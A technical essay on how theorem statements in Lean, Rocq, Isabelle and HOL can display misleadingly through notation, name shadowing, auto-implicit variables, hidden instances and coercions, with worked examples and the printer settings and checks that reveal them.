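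Lean settles overloading partly through types. If two notations match the same text and neither has priority, Lean keeps both and accepts the line when exactly one of them elaborates. That is convenient, though it means that the reader has to work out which reading fits. *Notations* has an example in which a single piece of text acquires two meanings on one line. Its notation `dup!` copies a term into both halves of a pair:

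```
def e : Nat × Int := dup! (2 + 2)
```

Lean elaborates the copies separately, the first as a natural number and the second as an integer, and `#print e` shows `(2 + 2, 2 + 2)`. This is harmless for addition, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so `dup! (2 - 3)` would give the pair (0, −1), and its two halves would still print identically.

Lean overloads `+` and `^` through type-class instances, which are a different mechanism from user-defined notation and allow more tricks. *Cheating at proofs using multiple instances* (Lee, 2025) uses them to prove in one line a statement that reads like Fermat's Last Theorem, without declaring any notation.

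### Precedence

How tightly symbols bind can decide whether a statement is true. If "and" (`/\`) binds more tightly than "or" (`\/`), then `True \/ False /\ False` means `True \/ (False /\ False)`, which is true. If "or" binds more tightly, it means `(True \/ False) /\ False`, which is false.

Rocq gives "and" level 80 and "or" level 85, and the lower level binds more tightly. In Lean, the higher number binds more tightly. An author who copies a notation's numbers from one prover to the other will get the groupings backwards.

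The first module that Rocq loads reserves the standard symbols and fixes their precedence and associativity (whether a chain groups from the left or the right), which can't change afterwards. New symbols have no such protection, but Rocq treats them as non-associative unless the author chooses otherwise, so a chain without brackets immediately causes an error.

Lean is more accommodating. Lean's *Notations and Precedence* gives the example

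```
notation:65 lhs:65 " ~ " rhs:65 => wobble lhs rhs
```

in which all three precedences are 65. These numbers don't determine how `a ~ b ~ c` groups, and in that case the parser groups from the right. An author who defines a kind of subtraction this way gets 8 − (4 − 2) from `8 ~ 4 ~ 2` without meaning to. The correct version puts 66 on the right-hand operand, as `infixl` does automatically. It is an easy slip to make, and a proof about the misgrouped formula will check without complaint.

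The printer leaves out the brackets that would reveal the mistake. `Set Printing Parentheses` restores them in Rocq, as does `declare [[show_brackets]]` in Isabelle. In Lean, setting `pp.notation` to `false` is enough, because operators then print as function calls, and nested calls need explicit brackets.

### When a file changes the language itself

Lean's developers have drawn a range of tools as "The Leaning Tower of Macros", with `notation` near the bottom. Above it are `macro`, which rewrites one piece of syntax into another, and `syntax` with `macro_rules`, which separates the grammar from the rewriting and lets others add rules. At the top is `elab_rules`, which lets a file supply its own elaboration code. These tools work on commands as well as terms, including the command that states a theorem.

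People discovered early on that they could add their own commands, and they did so without meaning to deceive anyone. In January 2021, Lau wanted Lean 4 to accept `lemma` in place of `theorem`, and another user posted a two-line macro that did it (Lau 2021, *lemma*). Johan Commelin joked that `conjecture` could now mean a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Replacing an existing command takes little more. Barton (2022), in *redefining def*, asked how to make every later `def` in a file carry a certain attribute. Gabriel Ebner sketched a scoped macro that would rewrite every `def` once someone opened its namespace, so a plain line such as `open Topos` would change the meaning of the commands below it. Tomas Skrivan then posted a working macro that caught the `theorem` command and printed its attributes. Simplified, the rest of what it did was

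```
theorem name params : statement := proof
    ⟶  def name params : statement := proof
```

He produced a `def` because, if the macro had produced a `theorem`, it would have gone on rewriting its own output forever. His version keeps the statement. A dishonest one could use

```
theorem name params : statement := proof
    ⟶  def name : True := trivial
```

Below such a rule, a file could contain `theorem goldbach`, followed by a formal statement that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes and several pages of proof. Lean would discard the statement and proof and record a definition called `goldbach` of type `True`. The statement and proof would only have to parse, since Lean would never elaborate them. `#check goldbach` would display `goldbach : True`, so this trick works only on someone who reads the file without querying it.

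Users can also replace Lean's parser. Lean's developers write their reference manual in Lean files, using an extension that replaces Lean's ordinary syntax with a Markdown-like language. An attacker could instead substitute a language that looks exactly like Lean but gives the same text a different meaning.

A reader can rely on source text only up to the first command that changes the language. That command must itself follow the rules in force before it, so the reader can recognize it. If she starts from a trusted library and finds no `notation`, `infix`, `syntax`, `macro`, `elab` or unfamiliar `open` before the theorem, she has fairly good reason to think the text means what it seems to. She also has to look for new instances and for definitions with familiar names. A text search does most of this checking, but it has to cover every imported file that she doesn't already trust. That is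 a lot to read in a long submission with dozens of files, many of which may define legitimate notation.

In Rocq, `Notation` and `Tactic Notation` cover terms and proof steps. Larger changes to the grammar use plugins written in OCaml, which a source file loads with `Declare ML Module`, according to Rocq's developer documentation. Isabelle theories can contain ML code directly, including functions that rewrite terms before display. In either system, a reader of an untrusted file should first look for embedded or loaded code.

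### Commands that look behind the notation

| | Trace a symbol | Display a theorem without notation |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Locate "<"`; `Print Visibility` for all interpretations in force | `Unset Printing Notations`, or `Set Printing All` |
| Lean | "go to definition" in the editor, then `#print` on the function | `set_option pp.notation false`, or `pp.all true` |
| Isabelle | Ctrl-click on the symbol; `print_syntax` for the whole grammar | `ML_val ‹Thm.prop_of @{thm name}›` |

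These commands are reliable against notation declarations. They are less reliable against code.

Setting `pp.notation` to `false` stops Lean's unexpanders, including handwritten ones. The Lean community's tutorial registers an unexpander for a function `myid` that makes `#check myid 12` print `id 12 : Nat`. The example has no `notation` line, so a search for that word would miss it, but with the option set to `false`, Lean still prints `myid`. Delaborators are harder to stop because the Lean Language Reference describes no option that disables them. The built-in ones follow the display options, but an author can register a new one for `Related` that ignores them, and Lean will then print whatever that author chose, even under `pp.all`. Lean's internal documentation says that `pp.all` should give different terms different text, but this holds only if every delaborator follows the options.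 `pp.raw` avoids delaborators by printing the stored expression directly.

A file can also replace the query commands, in the same way as `theorem`. Lean's manual uses `elab_rules` to define a new command, `#count_constants`, and the same mechanism accepts new rules for existing commands such as `#check`. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) classed `#print axioms` as user-interface code that might contain bugs, and Niels Voss added in the discussion that a file can modify the command's behavior. In *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) included changing what keywords do in his list of the ways he knew to trick Lean.

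Displaying the theorem from a separate file doesn't help much if that file imports the suspect one, because notations, macros and elaborators come along with the import unless their author marked them `local` or `scoped`. Running the proof through the kernel again doesn't help either. Lean's tool for that, lean4checker, would accept `goldbach : True` because the proof is correct. The Lean Language Reference therefore makes the tool's result conditional on nobody having used Lean's extensibility to change how the theorem statement reads. Where that is in doubt, it recommends comparing the theorem with a reference statement that a trusted person has written and elaborated in a separate environment, where the submitted file's notation has no effect.

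## How can a familiar name stand for something else?

Even without declaring any notation, an author can disguise a theorem by giving a new object a name that readers already know. If that name is already in use, the new object shadows the old one. Provers allow this in many situations because good names are scarce. For example, number theorists and ring theorists both use the word "prime" but define it differently.

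### How a prover finds the object behind a name

Each definition and theorem in Lean has a full name, such as `Nat.add`, and the part before the last dot is its namespace. Authors mostly write the short name and leave Lean to find the full one. The Lean Language Reference's *Identifiers* chapter gives the order of the search, which runs roughly as follows:

1. variables bound inside the formula, innermost first;
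2. section variables, which an author declares once for a whole stretch of a file;
3. names in the current namespace, then in the namespaces that enclose it;
4. names in other namespaces that the file has opened.

An earlier item on the list takes precedence over a later one, and Lean gives no warning. The Lean Language Reference's *Namespaces and Sections* shows this with a top-level `color` defined as "yellow" and a second `color`, defined as "green", inside the namespace `Forest`. A sentence built with `color` inside `Forest` reads "Lemons are green". To get "yellow" there, the author has to write `_root_.color`, where `_root_` stands for the top level.

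Lean reports an error only when its rules for resolving names can't choose between the candidates. If a file opens two namespaces that both contain an `x` of the same type, writing plain `x` causes an error. If one `x` is a string and the other a number, Lean chooses whichever fits the context, so `x` can mean different things on neighboring lines.

Rocq's full names record where an object came from. Coq's *Basic library files and modules management* gives the example `Coq.Bool.Bool.andb_true_l`, which begins with the name of the library. Importing a module lets a file use short names for the module's objects. In an example from Coq's *The Module System*, `Check T` fails before `Import Mod`, and afterwards `T` means `Mod.T`. HOL4, which is in the same family as HOL Light, groups constants by theory and writes the full name of truth as `bool$T`, according to HOL's guidebook.

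The printer converts objects back into names. A comment in Rocq's source code describes a function that looks for the shortest of `x`, `B.x`, `A.B.x` and `Mylib.A.B.x` that still denotes the right object. Lean also drops the namespace when the short name is enough. This keeps output readable, and the parser will normally resolve the short name to the same object. But if `x` now means something else, a reader who has the library's `x` in mind gets no sign of the change.

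### Twin primes in a few lines

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Nobody has proved it, but Lean should accept this file:

```
namespace NumberTheory

def Prime (n : Nat) : Prop := n > 1

theorem twin_primes (n : Nat) : ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨n + 2, by omega, by unfold Prime; omega, by unfold Prime; omega⟩

#check twin_primes
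```

Here "prime" means "greater than 1". Given any n, the proof offers n + 2 as p, and `omega`, which settles simple arithmetic, does the rest. The output should be

```
NumberTheory.twin_primes (n : Nat) : ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
```

Lean spells out the name of the theorem but shortens the names inside the statement. With `set_option pp.fullNames true in` before the `#check`, the end of the line becomes

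```
∃ p, p > n ∧ NumberTheory.Prime p ∧ NumberTheory.Prime (p + 2)
```

Closing the namespace and repeating the `#check` from outside has the same effect. A careful reader may now recall that Mathlib, the Lean community's mathematics library, calls its prime numbers `Nat.Prime`, but others may take `NumberTheory.Prime` for an official name. The namespace doesn't show who wrote the definition, because any Lean file can add names to any namespace. Readers can check what `Prime` means here with `#print Prime`, which displays the definition, `fun n => n > 1`.

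Rocq doesn't even require a namespace, since every file already has its own prefix:

```
From Stdlib Require Import Reals.

Definition continuity (f : R -> R) : Prop := True.

Theorem all_continuous : forall f : R -> R, continuity f.
Proof. intro f. exact I. Qed.
```

The standard library already defines `continuity` with its usual mathematical meaning. The new definition shadows it, so `Check all_continuous` should print `forall f : R -> R, continuity f`, which looks like a false claim that every real function, even a step function, is continuous. Older theorems can reveal the change. `Check derivable_continuous`, the library's result that differentiable functions are continuous, should now display `Ranalysis1.continuity` because the short name refers to the new definition. Rocq's *vernacular commands* chapter documents two direct checks. `Locate continuity` lists the objects with that name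 and the modules that define them, and `About continuity` gives the full name of the one the short name currently refers to.

### Redefining a constant

In both examples the old and new objects have different full names. Reusing the same full name would be far worse. Suppose a prover identified constants by name alone and let users redefine them:

| Step | What the prover holds |
|---|---|
| Define c as 0 | `c = 0` |
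| Define c again, as 1 | `c = 0` and `c = 1` |
| Combine the two | `0 = 1` |

The old theorem was true when the kernel accepted it, but its c now refers to a different object. A sound kernel must therefore either forbid the second definition or ensure that old theorems still refer to the old object.

Lean, Rocq and HOL Light forbid declaring the same full name twice. Rocq rejects a second `continuity` in the same module, and HOL Light's kernel raises an error if a script redeclares a constant.

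HOL4 allows more reuse of names. Constants in different theories can share a short name, and a user may redefine a constant within a single theory, in which case HOL4 renames the old one. The logic stays sound, but text already in a log or on a web page keeps the old spelling. A reader who sees an old theorem printed above a new definition of `c` could easily take the theorem to be about the new `c`. The function `dest_thy_const` returns a constant's name, theory and type, which is enough to distinguish constants from different theories.

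Theorems can have misleading names too. In HOL4's older style, a script saves a theorem with a line such as `val name1 = store_thm("name2", ...)`, where the two names need not match. The guidebook presents the newer `Theorem` syntax, which has only one name, partly as a fix for this.

### A variable with a constant's name

Lean looks for section variables before it looks for constants, so a variable can shadow a definition. An author could write this near the top of a long file:

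```
variable (Prime : Nat → Prop) (big : ∀ n, n > 1 → Prime n)
include big
```

The first line introduces an unspecified property called `Prime` and an assumption that every number above 1 has it. The second adds the assumption to each theorem below. Hundreds of lines later, the statement of `twin_primes` can appear exactly as before, with a proof that uses `big`. This time the source misleads and the output doesn't, because `#check` should print the added arguments:

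```
twin_primes (Prime : Nat → Prop) (big : ∀ (n : Nat), n > 1 → Prime n)
  (n : Nat) : ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
```

Rocq also has sections with variables and hypotheses, but it doesn't add them to the theorem until the section closes. Until then, `Check` shows the statement without them, while `Print Assumptions` lists them along with any axioms.

The problem here comes from the assumption `big`, not from the variable alone. A theorem that holds for every `Prime`, with no conditions attached, also holds for the real one, since anyone can substitute it. So displaying a variable as if it were a constant of the same type can turn a theorem into a falsehood only if an assumption somewhere restricts the variable. A reader who finds an unexpected variable should look for assumptions about it.

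In HOL4 those can be out of sight. If a user types a name that HOL4 doesn't know, the parser treats it as a variable and invents a type if it needs one. Every HOL4 theorem also carries a set of hypotheses, which the default display doesn't write out. Suppose someone works in a session where no theory defines `perfect`, assumes `perfect 3`, and concludes that an odd perfect number exists. The formula on the screen will be

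```
∃n. ODD n ∧ perfect n
```

No one knows whether there is an odd perfect number (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors). The function `hyp` returns a theorem's hypotheses, here `perfect 3`, and `set_trace "assumptions" 1` makes HOL4 print them with every theorem. To check whether a name is a variable or a constant, the reader can take the formula apart with `dest_term`, which labels variables `VAR` and constants `CONST`.

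Isabelle reads unknown names as variables too, but it displays them with a question mark once the theorem is proved, so a reader who saw `?perfect` could tell that it was a variable.

### Names that Lean has never heard of

Most Lean users expect a misspelled name to cause an error. By default, Lean instead turns an unknown name in the header of a definition or theorem into an extra implicit argument, if it can work out a type for it. This saves authors from declaring every type variable, but Lean's manual also shows what happens to a typing mistake. The author has defined a type `Answer` and then writes

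```
def select (choices : α × α × α) : Asnwer → α
```

Lean adds an implicit argument, `{Asnwer : Sort u_2}`, to `select`, so the misspelled name `Asnwer` stands for an arbitrary type. The definition fails later, when the author tries to distinguish the three possible answers, and the error message is about dot notation, not the misspelling.

The substitution argument applies here as well. A theorem about an arbitrary `Asnwer` is at least as strong as one about `Answer`, so a slip of this kind usually makes a theorem harder to prove, and the author finds out. It is much more dangerous in an axiom, where extra generality means assuming too much. Lean's type `Unit` has one element, so this would be harmless if the author had spelled it correctly:

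```
axiom only_one (a b : Unti) : a = b
```

As written, `only_one` means that any two elements of any type are equal. This is the same false claim that HOL Light displayed for the theorem about `U`, and it can be used to prove anything. `#check only_one` should show `{Unti : Sort u_1}` in the signature, and `#print axioms` would list `only_one` under any theorem that used it. If someone posts a statement as a challenge for others to prove, a similar misspelling could make the statement false, so that no honest entrant could succeed.

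Lean doesn't treat an unknown name as a variable when the name is applied to an argument, as `Prmie` is in `Prmie p`. This keeps most misspelled properties from becoming variables, but misspelled types and standalone propositions still can.

The order of the arguments matters too. On the Lean Zulip in November 2023, Nir Paz described losing time to a theorem whose first hypothesis was that a set `s` was nonempty and whose second argument introduced `s` as a set of real numbers. Because the hypothesis used `s` before it was introduced, Lean automatically created a new variable with that name. The theorem then had two different sets called `s`, and the hypothesis was about the wrong one.

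In August 2023 Eric Wieser, writing on the Lean Zulip, called this feature a "repeated footgun" for newcomers and experienced users alike, and proposed switching it off by default in Mathlib. It had to be switched back on in 317 files to keep everything compiling. By November it was off by default in Mathlib, but Wieser warned that people still had to disable it in their own projects. The manual still gives `true` as the default for both options that control it. `autoImplicit` governs the whole feature, and `relaxedAutoImplicit` extends it from names like `α` or `n1` to names of any length. If a reader puts `set_option autoImplicit false` at the top of a file and recompiles it, Lean should report "Unknown identifier" at each unknown name, as the Lean Language Reference's *About* page for that error explains.

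### A definition in a file nobody opens

All of these tricks leave a trace in the file that contains the theorem. The author can avoid that by moving the definition to an import. Baliuka (2023), in *Cheating detection in Lean?*, imagined someone claiming a prize with a short file that ends

```
import Mathlib
import EvilStuff

theorem proof_of_riemann_hyp : RiemannHypothesis := by
    exact Evil.actual_proof
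```

`EvilStuff` might be millions of lines long. Baliuka listed axioms, macros and a redefinition of `RiemannHypothesis` among the possible cheats. Johan Commelin replied that Lean would flag any attempt in `EvilStuff` to shadow definitions in Mathlib, which already has a `RiemannHypothesis`.

That is right as long as the full names are identical, because Lean won't load two files that define the same one. But the rules for finding names leave a way around it. `EvilStuff` can define `Contest.RiemannHypothesis` as some triviality, and the short file can add a line that looks like ordinary tidiness:

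```
namespace Contest
```

Lean looks for names in the current namespace first, so `RiemannHypothesis` now means the trivial definition there. The short file contains no definitions, and `#check` will show `RiemannHypothesis`.

Commelin's other suggestion does catch this. He advised using the submitted theorem to prove Mathlib's own version of the statement, and said that if this was difficult, the submitters had more homework to do. In this case a reader would add

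```
example : _root_.RiemannHypothesis := proof_of_riemann_hyp
```

and Lean would reject it, because the two propositions are different.

Even this test is useless if the copy of Mathlib is fake, which was another item on Baliuka's list. In an altered library, `Nat.Prime` could mean "greater than 1", and no display setting would reveal the change, because the full name would be correct. Many of Mathlib's theorems about primes would stop compiling, but the forger could delete the ones his proof doesn't need. Baliuka's answer was to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and compare it with the official copy's. The Lean Language Reference likewise says that relying on the blue check marks or `#print axioms` requires trusting the people who wrote the imported libraries.

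A reader can also test a definition by proving things about it. If `Nat.Prime 4` is provable, something is badly wrong. Commelin made a similar point about honest mistakes, saying that people would quickly find a faulty `RiemannHypothesis` once they tried to derive its known consequences.

The three systems treat the tricks like this at present:

| | Lean | Rocq | HOL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the same full name twice | error | error | allowed, old constant renamed |
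| Reuse a short name elsewhere | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Give a variable a constant's name | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Use an unknown name in a statement | becomes an argument by default | error | becomes a variable |
| Import an altered definition | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Warnings are rare. HOL4 prints a message when it has to invent a type for an unknown name, but not when the rest of the formula determines the type, as it does for `perfect` above.

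### Listing what a statement depends on

Pollack told readers to check every definition under a statement, which is easier with a list. Rocq can produce one. `Print Assumptions` gives only axioms, parameters and variables, while `Print All Dependencies` adds every constant the object depends on. For a theorem this includes everything in the proof, which may be enormous and doesn't affect the meaning. To leave the proof out, the reader can give the statement a name of its own:

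```
Definition statement : Prop := forall f : R -> R, continuity f.
Print All Dependencies statement.
```

The list should contain the file's own `continuity`, and `Print continuity` then shows that it is `True` for every function. According to the manual, the list covers assumptions and constants. Rocq treats inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their elements, as a separate kind of object, so the list may omit them and it is safer to `Print` them individually.

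Lean's `#print axioms` lists only axioms. Batteries, a supplementary library for Lean, adds `#print opaques`, which lists axioms and other definitions that Lean does not unfold. Neither command would list `NumberTheory.Prime`, because it is an ordinary definition. To find it, readers have to follow the definitions by hand or write a short program that collects the constants in the statement, then those in their types and definitions, and so on until no new ones appear.

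For `twin_primes` the first round gives eleven constants:

```
Exists   And   Nat   GT.gt   instLTNat   HAdd.hAdd   instHAdd
instAddNat   OfNat.ofNat   instOfNatNat   NumberTheory.Prime
```

Ten of the constants come with Lean, so a reader who trusts her copy of Lean has to look up only the eleventh, which comes from the file. She can make longer lists manageable the same way, provided she filters by the file that defines each constant and not by how official its name sounds. In HOL4, `dest_thy_const` gives a constant's theory, and searches of the theorem database mark definitions `Def` and proved results `Thm`.

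A program can also compare definitions if a trusted version of them exists. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, which checks submitted Lean proofs, has an error message for when the "type or value of definition has been changed".

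## What does the default display of a theorem leave out?

A display can mislead even when every symbol has its standard notation and every name its usual meaning, because printers leave out large parts of the term. Nobody is trying to deceive anyone in this Lean file:

```
theorem below : ∃ x : Int, x < 0 := ⟨-1, by decide⟩

#check below
```

The theorem says that some integer is less than zero, and −1 proves it. I expect Lean to print `below : ∃ x, x < 0`, without the `Int`. If a reader copies `∃ x, x < 0` into a new theorem, nothing in it specifies the type of x, so Lean defaults to the natural numbers. No natural number is less than zero, so Lean can refute the copied statement. Lean's default display is therefore not Pollack-consistent by Wiedijk's definition, and an ordinary theorem about a negative number is enough to show this. The cause is the same as in HOL Light's theorem about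 a type with one element.

### What provers hide, and why

According to *Options*, a list of Lean's settings, Lean by default prints the types of variables after "for all" (`pp.piBinderTypes` is on) but not the types of function arguments (`pp.funBinderTypes` is off). The function setting also covers variables after "there exists", because Lean represents `∃ x, x < 0` as `Exists` applied to the function that takes x to the statement `x < 0`.

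Rocq normally prints the types of variables after both quantifiers, but a file can turn this off for particular names. Coq's *Implicit arguments*, a chapter of the reference manual, describes the command `Implicit Types m n : nat`, which makes variables called m or n natural numbers unless the author specifies another type. Rocq then stops printing the type of any variable that has the expected one. The command works with any type, including `unit`, which has a single element:

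```
Implicit Types x y : unit.

Theorem all_equal : forall x y, x = y.
Proof. intros [] []. reflexivity. Qed.
```

`Check all_equal` should print `forall x y, x = y`. With `Unset Printing Use Implicit Types`, the types come back.

By default, Isabelle often hides a sort, which is a restriction on a type variable. The library theorem `add.commute` covers only types whose addition someone has proved commutative, because its type variable has the sort `ab_semigroup_add`. Isabelle displays the theorem as `?a + ?b = ?b + ?a`, without the sort, so it can look as if addition always commutes.

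Lean and Rocq have implicit arguments because a function that works on many types takes the type as an argument. In Rocq, the function `cons`, which adds an item to the front of a list, has three arguments: a type A, an item of type A and a list of items of type A. Rocq can infer A from the item, so it lets authors omit A and leaves it out when printing. Otherwise, a printed list of three numbers would include `nat` at least three times.

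An implicit argument is harder to work out when there is more than one candidate. Equality in Rocq has a hidden first argument, the type of the things being compared, which Rocq takes from the left-hand side. As a result, `Check Prop = nat` succeeds, while `Check nat = Prop` fails. In the first, the hidden argument is `Type`, which is broad enough to include both sides. In the second, it is `Set`, the type of `nat`, and `Prop` doesn't belong to `Set`. A reader who sees only the equals sign can't tell why the results differ.

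`Set` and `Type` are universes, which are types whose members are types. Lean and Rocq arrange universes in levels, each belonging to the next, because a universe that contained itself would make the logic inconsistent. Rocq hides the levels, so `Check Type` prints `Type : Type`, which looks as if `Type` contains itself. After `Set Printing Universes`, the two occurrences of `Type` have different labels, with the second one level higher. Lean prints `Type : Type 1` but hides the levels attached to constants such as `Eq`. Readers can usually ignore levels unless a theorem makes a claim about all types at once.

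Lean also replaces proofs inside a statement with `⋯`. This is harmless, since Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

The default display leaves out type-class instances and coercions (automatic conversions from one type to another). Both can change the mathematical content of a statement and are easy to miss.

### An addition that multiplies

When a Lean function takes a type-class instance, its definition puts that argument in square brackets. *Lecture 1*, from a Lean course, explains the brackets as an instruction to look the argument up in a database of known classes. Authors can add to this database. In May 2025, Rute posted a two-line file that does so:

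```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line declares that, on the natural numbers, `+` means `Nat.mul`, which is multiplication. The library already has an instance for `+` on the natural numbers, but Lean tries the newest one first. The second line then proves that 1 + 0 = 0, and Lean displays it that way. Under `pp.all`, the statement should read

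```
@Eq.{1} Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd.{0, 0, 0} Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd.{0} Nat instNatAdd)
    (@OfNat.ofNat.{0} Nat 1 (instOfNatNat 1))
    (@OfNat.ofNat.{0} Nat 0 (instOfNatNat 0)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat.{0} Nat 0 (instOfNatNat 0))
```

The `@` signs mean that all of a function's arguments follow, including the implicit ones, and the numbers in braces are universe levels. To check the proof, the kernel unfolds the left-hand side:

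`HAdd.hAdd 1 0` → `Add.add 1 0` → `Nat.mul 1 0` → `0`

In the first step, `instHAdd` uses the `Add` instance it contains, here `instNatAdd`. The second step replaces `Add.add` with the function in that instance. The last step uses the rule that n × 0 = 0. Both sides are now 0, so `rfl` works.

Rute lists what this file passes:

- `lake build`, which compiles the project;
- lean4checker;
- `#print axioms foo`;
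- `#check foo` and `#print foo`, which both show `1 + 0 = 0`.

He notes that this is not a soundness bug. The kernel accepted a true statement about multiplication, and the proof needs no axioms. The first three checks concern the proof, which is fine. The last two concern the statement, but their output omits the argument that matters.

In a normal file, the full term of `1 + 0 = 0` would contain `instAddNat` where this one contains `instNatAdd`. The two names have the same ten letters in a different order. `#print instNatAdd` displays the definition, with `Nat.mul` in it. A reader can also ask Lean whether the two instances agree:

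```
example : instNatAdd = instAddNat := rfl
```

Lean should reject this line. Testing `+` on an easy sum is less reliable, because 2 + 2 = 4 is true whether `+` means addition or multiplication.

The word `local` limits the effect of the instance to Rute's file, but it doesn't alter the theorem. A file that imports `foo` will use ordinary addition, and `#check foo` will still print `1 + 0 = 0`. There the reader can prove `1 + 0 ≠ 0`, and she can expose the mismatch by writing

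```
example : 1 + 0 = 0 := foo
```

which Lean should reject. However, if Rute had left out the word `local`, his instance would also apply in her file, and Lean would accept the line. A tool that compares the full term with a reference statement doesn't have this weakness.

Something similar works in Rocq. Coq has an example with one class for operations on a type and another for operations whose arguments can change places, in which addition is the standard operation on `nat`. Here is a version with different names and a theorem added at the end:

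```
Class Operation (T : Type) := combine : T -> T -> T.
Instance add_nat : Operation nat := Nat.add.

Class Swappable (T : Type) (f : Operation T) :=
  swap : forall a b : T, combine a b = combine b a.
Arguments Swappable _ {_}.

Theorem strange : @Swappable nat Nat.sub -> 0 = 1.
Proof. intro H. exact (H 0 1). Qed.
```

The theorem is that if subtraction is commutative, then 0 = 1. This is true because 0 − 1 is 0 on the natural numbers and 1 − 0 is 1. But the `Arguments` line made the operation implicit, so `Check strange` should print `Swappable nat -> 0 = 1`. Rocq would parse that text as a statement about addition, which is commutative, so the copied statement is false. With `Set Printing Implicit`, Rocq prints `@Swappable nat Nat.sub` instead.

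Rocq's `Printing Implicit Defensive` option, on by default, prints some implicit arguments that might be hard to recover. It doesn't help here because the author marked the operation as implicit by hand.

Isabelle doesn't allow Rute's trick on the natural numbers, since it accepts only one definition of `+` for each type. An author could still define a new type with an unusual `+` and rely on the default display to hide the type.

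### Subtraction that stops at zero

Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 on the natural numbers, which is a sensible convention. *From Nil to Nat Arithmetic*, a set of exercises in Lean, has students adopt it because they don't have negative numbers yet. But people who later convert the result to an integer may expect −1 and get 0.

Suppose a programmer stores account balances as natural numbers and wants to prove that no withdrawal can leave an account overdrawn. Integers can be negative, so she states the result with integers:

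```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ ((balance - withdrawal : Nat) : Int) := by omega
```

Lean accepts the theorem and displays the conclusion as `0 ≤ ↑(balance - withdrawal)`, where the arrow marks a conversion. But the subtraction happens on the natural numbers, before the conversion, so the result can never be negative. The theorem therefore holds even when the withdrawal is larger than the balance. The user probably wanted `0 ≤ ↑balance - ↑withdrawal`, which is false in that case.

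| Display | What happens | Balance 50, withdrawal 80 |
|---|---|---|
| `↑(balance - withdrawal)` | subtract natural numbers, then convert | 0 |
| `↑balance - ↑withdrawal` | convert both, then subtract integers | −30 |

The display is enough to tell these apart, but the reader has to notice where the arrow is and know that the meaning of `-` depends on the type. The source is no easier to read. If the programmer had written `(balance - withdrawal : Int)`, with one type annotation instead of two, Lean would have converted each number first and she would have found that her theorem was unprovable. If she had moved the subtraction into a function called `remaining`, the display would have been `0 ≤ ↑(remaining balance withdrawal)`, with no minus sign to alert the reader.

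When a theorem is about specific numbers, the display can have no arrows at all. Lean can prove both `(2 : Nat) - 3 = 0` and `(2 : Int) - 3 = -1`, and it displays them as `2 - 3 = 0` and `2 - 3 = -1`, which look contradictory in the same log. Turning on `pp.numericTypes` adds the type to each numeral.

Isabelle and HOL Light print the conversion as a function, so the two expressions appear as `int (a - b)` and `int a - int b` in Isabelle and as `&(a - b)` and `&a - &b` in HOL Light. Rocq hides more. Coq's *Implicit Coercions* states that Rocq does not print coercions by default, and it doesn't put an arrow in their place. An author can exploit this with a conversion that discards information:

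```
Definition nonzero (n : nat) : bool := negb (Nat.eqb n 0).
Coercion nonzero : nat >-> bool.

Theorem same : nonzero 1 = nonzero 2.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

The function `nonzero` returns `true` for every number except 0, so the theorem amounts to `true = true`. The second line declares `nonzero` to be a coercion, and `Check same` should then print `same : 1 = 2`. If the reader enters `1 = 2` as a statement, Rocq interprets it as a claim about natural numbers and can refute it. `Set Printing Coercions` makes Rocq display both uses of `nonzero`, and `Print Coercions` lists every coercion in force. In Lean, the most misleading display an author could produce with this method is `↑1 = ↑2`, where the arrows show that a coercion has been applied to each number.

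### Settings that reveal the hidden parts

Lean has more than seventy settings whose names begin with `pp.`, most of which have nothing to do with the meaning of a theorem. These are the useful ones, along with their counterparts in the other three provers:

| Prover | Setting | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | `set_option pp.funBinderTypes true` | types of variables after `∃` and `fun` |
| | `set_option pp.numericTypes true` | the type of each numeral |
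| | `set_option pp.coercions.types true` | the type that each arrow converts to |
| | `set_option pp.explicit true` | implicit arguments, including instances |
| | `set_option pp.universes true` | universe levels of constants |
| | `set_option pp.all true` | all hidden arguments, types and levels, with notation off |
| Rocq | `Unset Printing Use Implicit Types` | variable types hidden by `Implicit Types` |
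| | `Set Printing Implicit` | implicit arguments, including instances |
| | `Set Printing Coercions` | coercions |
| | `Set Printing Universes` | universe levels |
| | `Set Printing All` | implicit arguments, coercions and variable types, with notation off |
| Isabelle | `declare [[show_types]]` | types of variables |
| | `declare [[show_sorts]]` | types, and the sorts of type variables |
| | `declare [[show_consts]]` | types of the constants in a proof goal |
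| HOL Light | `print_types_of_subterms := 2;;` | types of all variables and constants (recent versions) |
| | `reverse_interface_mapping := false;;` | the constant behind an overloaded symbol |

HOL Light has no instances. An overloaded `-` is shorthand for one of several constants, such as `int_sub` for integers. HOL Light prints `int_sub` if the mapping from constants back to shorthand is turned off.

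The two settings with "all" in their names, Rocq's `Printing All` and Lean's `pp.all`, don't show everything. In Rocq's source code, the settings that `Printing All` changes don't include the one for universe levels, so a reader has to ask for those separately. Rocq's manual says that the printer also replaces subterms beyond a certain depth, 50 by default, with dots. `Set Printing Depth` raises the limit. Lean's `pp.all` lifts a similar limit on depth, but not `pp.maxSteps`, which stops the printer after 5,000 subexpressions. Any dots in the output mean that part of the statement is missing.

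A more serious gap in `pp.all` comes from the way it interacts with other options. The definitions in Lean's documentation show that `pp.all` changes the default values of options such as `pp.explicit`, but it doesn't override a value that someone has set by name. Suppose the author of a file writes this above Rute's theorem:

```
set_option pp.explicit false
```

Setting `pp.explicit` to `false` affects later uses of `pp.all` in the same file, even though `false` is already the default. The display should then be long and technical-looking but omit all implicit arguments, including `instNatAdd`. Setting `pp.instances` to `false` has a narrower effect. Lean prints the implicit arguments but puts a placeholder where each instance would be, and `pp.all` doesn't override that setting either. The simplest remedy is to import the file into a separate one and run the query there, since Lean's options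 don't carry over through imports. A reader who has to stay in the same file can set `pp.explicit` and `pp.instances` to `true`.

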